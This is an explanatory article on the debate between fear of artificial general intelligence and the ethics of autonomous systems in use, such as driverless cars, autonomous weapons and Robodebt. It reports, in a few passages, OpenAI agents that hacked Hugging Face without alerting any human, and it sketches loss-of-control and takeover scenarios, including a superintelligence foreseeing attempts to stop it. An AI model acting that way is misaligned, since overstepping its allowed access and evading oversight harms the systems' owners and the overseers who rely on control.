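# Fear of artificial general intelligence and the ethics of autonomous systems already in use

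## Fear of general AI and the ethics of machines already in use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Many people, including some AI researchers, fear that AGI or a more capable AI could escape human control and end human life. Others work on the ethics of machines that already act on their own, such as driverless cars, weapons that select targets, programs that score loan applicants, and software that runs errands online. They study the deaths, discrimination, fraud, surveillance and job losses that AI systems already cause.

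People often treat concern about general AI and concern about machines already in use as rivals, though they could hold both, just as they can worry about both cancer and road deaths. The usual charge, called the distraction claim here, is that attention to existential risk reduces the attention or action that present harms receive.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused it and his former employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives", as Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) recounts. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. By the end of the month, the Los Angeles Times commentary *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) had replied by repeating the charge that such warnings distract from harms the industry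 causes now, such as job losses and environmental damage from data centres.

### The basic terms

There is no agreed test for AGI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to shape, defines it as AI that matches human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a lower standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives equal weight to ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard psychological model of human intelligence, and adapts human tests to score machines on them. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and its GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, with both scoring zero on storing new long-term memories. Newer models have since replaced both, so the scores are now more useful as an example of the method than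 as a measure of current AI.

Other researchers reject this definition or consider it incomplete. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not meaningfully general and is therefore a poor standard for generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that nobody has settled whether a system counts as AGI if it performs well only when a person prompts it. Two people can therefore agree on everything a system does and still disagree on whether it is AGI. An uncontroversial example would be a single program that could keep a firm's books, translate its contracts and learn an unfamiliar office job about as well as a competent new hire.

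Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than all humans in nearly every field. A 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize the word. A chess program that beats every living player does not qualify, because it can only play chess. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that would qualify, one able to raise its own money on the financial markets, sway public opinion with persuasive content, and foresee human attempts to stop it.

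An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or, following the philosopher Toby Ord, of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse of civilisation or a dystopia from which no recovery is possible. A disaster that killed a million people and left the rest to rebuild would not qualify, but a pathogen that killed everyone would, whether a person or a machine designed it. According to Swoboda and colleagues, people in the AI debate mostly mean extinction, though they also use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" interchangeably. The best-known warning is a single sentence that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, reprinted in Undark's *AI Creators Want Us to Believe AI Is an Existential Threat. Why?* (2023). It calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed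 it, including executives of the companies that build AI.

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. A driverless car, for example, brakes or swerves before any passenger could consent. The opposite arrangement is a "human in the loop", in which, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, people review and approve actions before the system executes them. Autonomy in this sense does not depend on how intelligent the system is. A simple program that rejects loan applications with no clerk reading them is autonomous. If a program only drafts advice for a doctor to accept or refuse, it is not autonomous, however advanced it is.

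A software agent is an autonomous system that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to pursue a task. It is built on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to write, translate or summarise. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) calls definitions of AI agents "nebulous" and notes that different fields use the term differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the ability to make plans and delegate work to other agents in its description of agents, and its companion report lists agents as a rapidly growing source of risks. The year's most prominent examples are the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source software, without alerting any human. Texas Public Radio includes the episode among several that companies disclosed over the summer. Like driverless cars, such agents are already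 in use, but they can do many kinds of task, so they are harder to place on one side of the debate.

### Four meanings of "the gap"

People who talk about a gap between fear of AGI and the ethics of machines in use may mean any of four things.

One difference is between harms now and harms later, usually labelled "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, collected definitions of the two labels and found that they mix four things: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Even the two that concern time don't always match. A biased scoring system already exists today, but the inequality it contributes to may outlast everyone who built it.

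This confusion has led people to argue about different questions. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once answered Bostrom with survey data in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on it arriving soon. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, add that the labels imply a judgment, since "near-term" suggests short-sightedness and "long-term" suggests vision. The labels are also inaccurate, because bias, a "near-term" concern, will persist for the foreseeable future, while Coxon's "long-term" warning concerned the end of this decade.

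Another gap is in capability, between narrow and general systems. A narrow system does one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. AGI would do nearly all tasks. Today's large language models fall between the two. Bengio and colleagues use the term "general-purpose AI" for models that perform a wide variety of tasks, without implying that the models equal people at every one.

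More general systems on this scale are not necessarily more dangerous than narrow ones. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that if a country connected AI to an automatic nuclear strike system, a flawed and not very intelligent program would be more likely than a superintelligent one to set off a disaster. Someone can therefore fear mass death from AI even if they think AGI is a fantasy.

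An AI system can cause harm because it is out of control or because it does what its owner wants. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. A camera network that tracks a government's critics, by contrast, harms people by working as its owner intended. Many accidents fit neither description well. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian has not escaped human control in this sense, but its owner did not want the collision either. Bengio and colleagues therefore sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. They class loss of control as a malfunction, along with ordinary unreliability.

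This division also appears within the extinction debate. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two routes to extinction, one through accidents and misuse and the other through AI systems that adopt goals contrary to human interests. As an example of misuse, they cite a 2022 demonstration in which Urbina and colleagues had an AI system for designing medicines generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than known ones. Better methods of keeping AI obedient would not help in that case, because the software did what its users asked. Laws against misuse would do little to stop a system that is no longer under human control.

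The remaining gap is a social one between two communities of researchers. The AI safety community focuses on the risk of losing control over advanced systems, while the AI ethics community focuses on present harms. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, is the best-known voice in the safety community. Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, is a leading voice in the ethics community. Both communities use the term "alignment" for the effort to make AI systems fit human values, but safety researchers tend to treat it as a problem of control and ethics researchers as a problem of justice.

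Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the AI safety and AI ethics research communities are. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that matched a list of safety or ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. In the co-authorship network they built from these papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one community, and 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two.

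The division is real but less clean than that headline number suggests. Among the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, Roytburg and Miller classed 51 per cent as mixed because their work matched keywords from both lists. Co-authorship also measures collaboration rather than agreement. Bristow and colleagues warn against treating the communities as two opposed camps. Texas Public Radio's guide describes several other factions, including one that wants faster AI development and another that regards AI as a powerful but normal technology.

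### Three versions of the distraction claim

The distraction claim contains at least three propositions, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

In the most psychological version of the argument, warnings that AI may kill everyone make individuals less concerned about present harms, such as a biased hiring program. Testing this requires an experiment that shows some people a warning and comparable people something else, then asks both groups how much present harms worry them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, conducted online. According to DIZH, a Zurich digitalisation programme, over 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom took part, and their concern about current problems stayed high. Even a flawless experiment of this kind cannot test the other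 versions, because newspapers, foundations and parliaments do not divide their effort the way survey respondents divide their worry.

A second version, about those institutions, holds that warnings of extinction take up news space, money and legislative time that would otherwise go to present harms. Roytburg and Miller put it in terms of finite talent, funding and attention, and Bristow and colleagues report the complaint that extinction talk distracts regulators, academics and funders. The relevant evidence is the number of articles, grants and bills over time.

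However, an increase in articles about extinction does not show that the subject is crowding out present harms. That would require the increase to have caused a fall in coverage of present harms, and coverage of both can grow if coverage of AI as a whole is growing. Swoboda and colleagues assess claims of this sort by asking whether the supposed effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it draws effort away from present harms. A rise in investment after 2022, for instance, might owe more to the success of ChatGPT than to anyone's warnings. Present harms could also receive more money every year and still receive less than they would have without a competing concern. Counts alone cannot rule that out, so a good test needs some comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

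The last version says that the warnings change who is held responsible. If the danger is a machine that escapes human control, the company that built and released it can seem like a bystander, or even the expert to consult. The Los Angeles Times commentary makes this argument about the hacking episodes of 2026, saying that the systems remained under their handlers' control and that the handlers encouraged the behaviour and stopped paying attention. *AI and the falling sky*, a journal article, raises a related worry about conflicts of interest when technology leaders direct public debate on ethics.

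To find out whether fear of general AI shifts responsibility for machines already in use, researchers have to examine whom reporters blame, whom legislators place under a duty and whom courts order to pay, and whether these change when extinction dominates the discussion. Surveys of public concern and counts of articles cannot settle the question. A newspaper could cover a fatal crash at greater length than ever and still attribute it to the machine. It also matters who benefits from any shift, although a warning can be true even if a company benefits from it.

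### The three main answers

Some people, many of them in AI ethics, think talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes, and they want attention and regulation to go to those harms and the companies behind them. Others argue that extinction would be so much worse than any present harm that even a modest probability of it deserves priority. A third group argues that both problems stem from competitive pressure and weak accountability, and that some measures could help with both. For example, the independent audits that TIME describes have exposed bias in facial recognition and might also catch a system escaping human control.

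## The ethical problems of autonomous systems in use

People already have to decide what to do when a machine that acts without human approval hurts someone. Much of the practical ethics of autonomous systems concerns who should answer for the harm and how much control people must keep over the machine beforehand. Philosophers have developed a concept for each problem, and a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 is a good test of both concepts.

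### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap occurs when an autonomous system does harm and it seems that no person can fairly be blamed. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with how we assign blame for harm done by ordinary objects. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, we blame the person who lit it, but if it explodes, we blame the manufacturer, because nobody who lights a candle expects that. In both cases we blame whoever had control.

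Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory make it harder to hold an operator or programmer responsible for what they do. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that records which kinds of terrain were easy to cross and uses that record to choose its route. If it falls into a hole, the operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and that the vehicle relied on experience it gathered on Mars. Similarly, an office lift that learns traffic patterns could leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors in order to improve, so its maker cannot remove them all in advance. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be fairly blamed for them, and that giving up such machines is not a realistic option.

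The argument is strongest for single, unpredictable errors. A lift manufacturer may be unable to predict which passengers its lift will strand, but it knows there will be some, and it decides how long to test the lift and what to tell buyers. Matthias grants in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning. With a car or a weapon, the manufacturer could be to blame mostly for those earlier decisions.

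In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who should be held responsible if an autonomous weapon does something that would normally count as a war crime, and he finds no satisfactory candidate. The designers are not one, because they built the weapon to act on its own. In a passage that Danaher (2017) quotes in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, Sparrow rules out the machine because nobody can punish it. Blaming the officer who ordered its use would sometimes mean holding him entirely responsible for actions he could not control. Because a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, Sparrow concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical.

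Human Rights Watch (2015) made this argument in legal terms. International humanitarian law requires personal accountability for war crimes, which must be committed with intent. A fully autonomous weapon could commit an act that would be a crime if a person had intended it, and courts might have nobody to convict.

Other philosophers reply that such a weapon is a tool, and that the existing morality of war is enough to decide whom to blame for its use. On this view, a commander who releases a weapon he does not understand is reckless, much like one who shells a town without finding out who lives there. That seems right for careless commanders, but it is less convincing for one who had good reason to trust the weapon and was unlucky.

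### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the requirement that a system's actions respond to human reasons and can be traced to a person who understands the system. Campaigners and diplomats used the phrase in the debate on weapons before anyone had a detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They begin by arguing that a human presence is not enough, since a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in every attack without judging any of them.

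Their first condition is tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it, even if those facts change. They illustrate a failure with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave good results only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

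The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. That person need not be present. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we trace the responsibility back to the decision to drink.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can use these two conditions to explain how a responsibility gap arises without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them. The commanders accept that they are responsible but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Nobody both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use, so tracing fails. Better training might close this gap even if no human approved each shot.

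Control in this sense does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war has it under meaningful control and is still guilty of a crime. The theory also leaves open whose reasons a system should track and how reliably it must do so, so two engineers could accept the definition and disagree about whether a particular car meets it.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

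On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was testing as a driverless car struck and killed her at 39 miles an hour. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

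| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle (radar) | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | An unknown object (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Alternately in the next lane and standing still |
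| 2.6 | A bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Fully in the car's path; held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle | Sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow gradually |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It was also not designed to account for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

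Two decisions about braking made this worse. Uber had programmed the car to wait for one second after detecting an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not to reduce the force of an unavoidable one. The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber had switched it off during tests to avoid possible radar interference. When Thatcham Research, a British organisation, later re-enacted the crash with a dummy on a closed course, a standard Volvo with that braking either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

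Uber relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to step in. A camera inside the car showed that she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on a different phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

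The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and called it a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one and rarely checked how its drivers behaved, although it could have. The NTSB listed these failures of oversight as contributing causes, along with Arizona's weak supervision of testing and Herzberg's crossing where she did, with methamphetamine in her blood.

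Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. A county attorney from outside the Phoenix area reviewed the case against Uber because the local prosecutors had worked with the company. In a one-page letter, the county attorney (Polk, 2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part but gave no legal reasoning. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR, her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame, and the prosecutor answered that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". By then, Uber had settled with Herzberg's family. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether anyone could reasonably respond instantly after watching for a long time.

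Matthias's gap fits this case poorly, because the fatal behaviour came from choices made by people at Uber, not from something the car had taught itself on the road. They chose the one-second delay, the rule that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, and the single driver. The company changed all three after the crash. The NTSB found that they should have anticipated jaywalkers, since Uber trained its drivers to expect them. Many people were to blame, but each had made only part of the decision, and prosecutors charged only the driver. Her duty was clear and she neglected it, which made her far easier to prosecute than an engineering department.

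The system failed the tracking condition, because the software could not reliably respond to a person in the road outside a crosswalk, and few facts matter more to a driver. Whether it met the tracing condition is less clear. Read literally, the condition requires only one informed person, and Uber's engineers knew how the braking worked. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want designers to make sure that people are psychologically able to do the tasks they are given. Uber assigned one person to spend hours watching a car that mostly drove itself, and did little to check that she could.

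### Driverless cars in 2025 and 2026

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, is the largest American operator of driverless cars and runs about 4,000 of them, carrying passengers with nobody in the driving seat. It reports that over 271 million miles to the end of June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or worse (Infobae, *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*, 2026).

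Those figures come from the company itself, but outside researchers have found something similar. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same four cities. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer police-reported crashes. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

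Companies must report even trivial contacts, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. To make the comparison fair, the institute's researchers went through 736 reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the 22 per cent that a human driver would probably have reported. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company volunteered its mileage.

Raw crash counts can mislead. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), but it had also put many more cars on the road. More than 80 per cent of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injury. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 of the more serious crashes nationwide between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo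 from behind. Most of Waymo's own mistakes came from excessive caution, as when a car stopped in a freeway lane near the Golden Gate Bridge and two other vehicles collided while passing it.

Infobae reports that some critics say comparing new cars full of sensors with all human-driven cars, including old cars and those with distracted drivers, may mainly show that automatic emergency braking works. The evidence on injuries is still good for the cities where Waymo operates. There is much less evidence on deaths, because Americans drive about three trillion miles a year and Waymo has driven only a tiny fraction of that.

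A good average safety record can also hide a specific failure, because a car can be safer than a human driver on most streets and still not respond correctly to a stopped school bus. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars sometimes passed school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the repair had worked, since most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished the repair. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

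These cars have no safety driver who could be prosecuted, as Vasquez was. A recall makes the manufacturer responsible for repairs without requiring proof that any person was at fault, which avoids part of the problem Matthias described. Civil courts can also divide responsibility. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 death involving its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The jury assigned the other two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver, who had been reaching for his phone. Such damages do not settle whether anyone deserves moral blame, but they give companies a reason to prevent future crashes.

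### Weapons and welfare payments

Facts are harder to establish in war, where there is usually no independent investigator. The most discussed case is Lavender, a system that Israel's army used in Gaza. Citing six unnamed intelligence officers, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024 that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The army disputes this account. It says that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently.

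In both accounts a person approved the strikes, so Lavender was not fully autonomous. If the officers are right, however, the approval was like the soldier pressing a button when a light comes on. Having a human in the loop would then have satisfied a procedural rule but left the judgment to the software.

In February 2026 Anthropic, whose models the US Defense Department was using, refused to drop two restrictions from its terms, one against mass surveillance of Americans and one against fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The department said that it had no plans for either use but wanted the models available for every lawful purpose, and that a supplier should not set military policy. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the department moved to label the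 company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. Amodei is among the executives who warn about far more capable AI, but here he objected to a use of existing models.

International law has moved slowly. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2015, AI researchers added to the pressure for a ban with an open letter. In December 2024, 166 countries supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and three opposed it. But the treaty's expert group works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The group's current mandate is to draft elements of an instrument in time for a review conference scheduled for November 2026, and it leaves open whether the instrument would be binding.

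Autonomous systems can also do great harm without any violence or much intelligence. From 2015 the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to find people who had supposedly received too much welfare. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those on benefits. The scheme then demanded repayment unless the person could prove they had not been overpaid.

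Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed more than 1.7 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023 and found that government lawyers had raised doubts about its legality before it began. The scheme did not use machine learning, and its error was predictable enough that officials could have worked it out by hand. People who received the demands had great difficulty finding anyone who would take responsibility for them because officials did not want to examine the scheme.

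### The Moral Machine and its critics

The best-known experiment in machine ethics concerned a much rarer situation, in which a driverless car cannot avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza, Kim and colleagues, 2018) reported on an online game in which players chose between two outcomes, such as staying on course and killing three elderly pedestrians or swerving into a barrier and killing the passengers. The scenarios varied nine features, including the victims' number, age, sex and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The game collected nearly 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories.

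Players of the Moral Machine, an online game about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian countries, and players from countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards jaywalkers. The players were volunteers and more often young, male and educated than the public, so the results do not represent whole countries. They also don't show what a car ought to do. A German government commission had already advised in 2017 that cars should never choose between victims by age.

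Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, argues that crash dilemmas are rare and that the ethical problems of driverless cars arise mostly in mundane situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with a poor view or turning across traffic. The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, supports his argument. Participants in the Moral Machine experiment judged whether a car should give less weight to a jaywalker's life, but Uber's car could not recognise that a jaywalker was in front of it. Better tracking, active emergency braking and a second employee in the car would have done more to protect Herzberg than any ranking of victims.

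This is a smaller version of the distraction claim. In both disputes, critics say that a dramatic hypothetical case draws attention away from ordinary failures that need it more. They also say that such cases overstate what machines can do, since they involve a car that can tell a doctor from a burglar or an AI that can outwit humanity, while actual systems fail at much simpler tasks.

Defenders of the dilemmas reply that the extreme case exposes a choice engineers already make. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care About the Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, compare this choice to the metal bars some drivers fit to the front of their cars, which protect the people inside but make a collision worse for pedestrians. No single crash looks like a dilemma, but over thousands of crashes the bars change who dies. In the same way, a car that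 keeps further from lorries may have to pass closer to cyclists, and somebody has to decide how much closer. People who worry about AGI can similarly reply that thinking about a machine beyond human control helps with less capable ones, such as the software agents that broke into real systems in 2026.

That reply is stronger for cars than it might seem, because software applies the same trade-off to an entire fleet, while human drivers would each make their own. The analogy with AGI is incomplete, however, because many people who fear extinction base their case on the size of the possible loss, and no car crash could cause a loss that large.

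The charge of distraction in either dispute also requires evidence that someone neglected the ordinary problem because of the dramatic one. The NTSB attributed Uber's failures in the Tempe crash to poor risk assessment and supervision. It did not find that engineers had neglected the brakes because they were preoccupied with trolley problems.

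## How the two discussions came apart, 1960 to 2023

### Wiener and Good

The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), treated ordinary malfunctions and the loss of human control as one subject. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins by rejecting the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Some checkers programs of the time adjusted their play by studying past games, and after 10 to 20 hours they could beat the people who had programmed them.

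He added that a machine can be dangerous without being more intelligent than people, because it may be faster. He wrote that a car may already have hit a wall by the time its driver reacts. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener also thought it likely that learning machines would decide when to launch weapons. They would have to practise on war games, because fighting enough real wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. The factory and the war machine both go wrong because the goal they are given differs from what people want. Wiener argued that when people cannot interrupt a machine in time, they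 need to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener then compared machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and the two conflict. Wiener thought that as machines improved, they were getting closer to dominating people, as the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had predicted. But the bottle factory in his example needs only a simple program, so a reader could accept most of the article without believing Butler's prediction.

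In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Baum, 2018, *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*).

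Good's article opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. According to the writer James Barrat, Good had changed his mind by 1998 and suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because competition between countries would prevent anyone from stopping the machines. Good's argument never depended on what the machines of 1965 could do, so people could develop it without studying machines in use.

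The early predictions of human-level AI failed, and funding and interest fell in what became known as the AI winter. Most researchers turned to narrow programs that did one job well. Baum cites the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who described colleagues avoiding more ambitious work because they feared losing their respectability.

### Robot ethics and the intelligence explosion

In the 2000s, two small groups of specialists took up parts of what Wiener had discussed. Engineers and philosophers met in Sanremo, Italy, in January 2004 for the first symposium on "roboethics", which concerns the duties of people who design and use robots. Others worked on "machine ethics" and asked whether a machine could follow moral rules. The philosophers Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who published the book *Moral Machines* on this question in 2008, pointed out that a machine may not be able to compute what a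 moral theory requires quickly enough to act in an emergency, as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) recount in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*.

Meanwhile, the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, developed Good's idea. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study this and other threats to humanity.

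The people involved did not yet see the subjects as rivals. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), two of the writers most associated with extinction risk, discussed both in one chapter. *The ethics of artificial intelligence* opens with a bank whose software recommends which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that the software is not given applicants' race, but a test with equally qualified applicants shows that it accepts white ones and rejects black ones. It may be using their addresses as a substitute for race. Bostrom and Yudkowsky warn that nobody may be able to find out if the software is a neural network. The chapter ends with a discussion of machines more intelligent than people.

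The main American association of AI researchers, the AAAI, also considered both topics. In 2008 it set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, with one subgroup on losing control of AI, another on nearer-term disruption and a third on ethical and legal problems. In a passage that Russell and colleagues quote, the first subgroup reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion but wanted more research on how to prevent complex systems from behaving unexpectedly.

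### The warnings and letters of 2014 and 2015

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014, and its fears soon reached a wider public. Elon Musk wrote in August that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. New methods had recently made AI much better at recognising speech and images, and Baum notes that this progress made the dramatic forecasts seem more plausible.

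Hawking's fuller account of the problem covered more than the remark that made headlines. He wrote *Stephen Hawking* (2014) for The Independent with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They discussed autonomous weapons in the near term, economic upheaval in the medium term and, further ahead, machines that redesign themselves. They wrote that the effects of AI depend at first on who controls it, but that "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

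The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark had helped found to reduce existential risks, brought researchers together in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015. It invited a talk from Heather Roff, an expert on autonomous weapons from a group that had co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. An open letter followed on 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge.

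The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called for research to make AI systems "do what we want them to do" and did not mention extinction. More than 8,000 people signed it within the year, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Musk, as well as Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who later became prominent critics of fears about superintelligence. Such a vague text was easy to agree with, so the signatures are better evidence that one document could cover both subjects than that the signatories agreed on their relative importance.

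The letter linked to a much more specific research agenda by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark. Under "short-term" priorities they listed unemployment, legal liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. They noted that if driverless cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, the manufacturers might get 20,000 lawsuits and no thanks. Under "long-term" priorities they put the control of AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. They used the same four headings for the technical work on both sets of priorities.

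| Heading | Short-term problem | Long-term problem |
|---|---|---|
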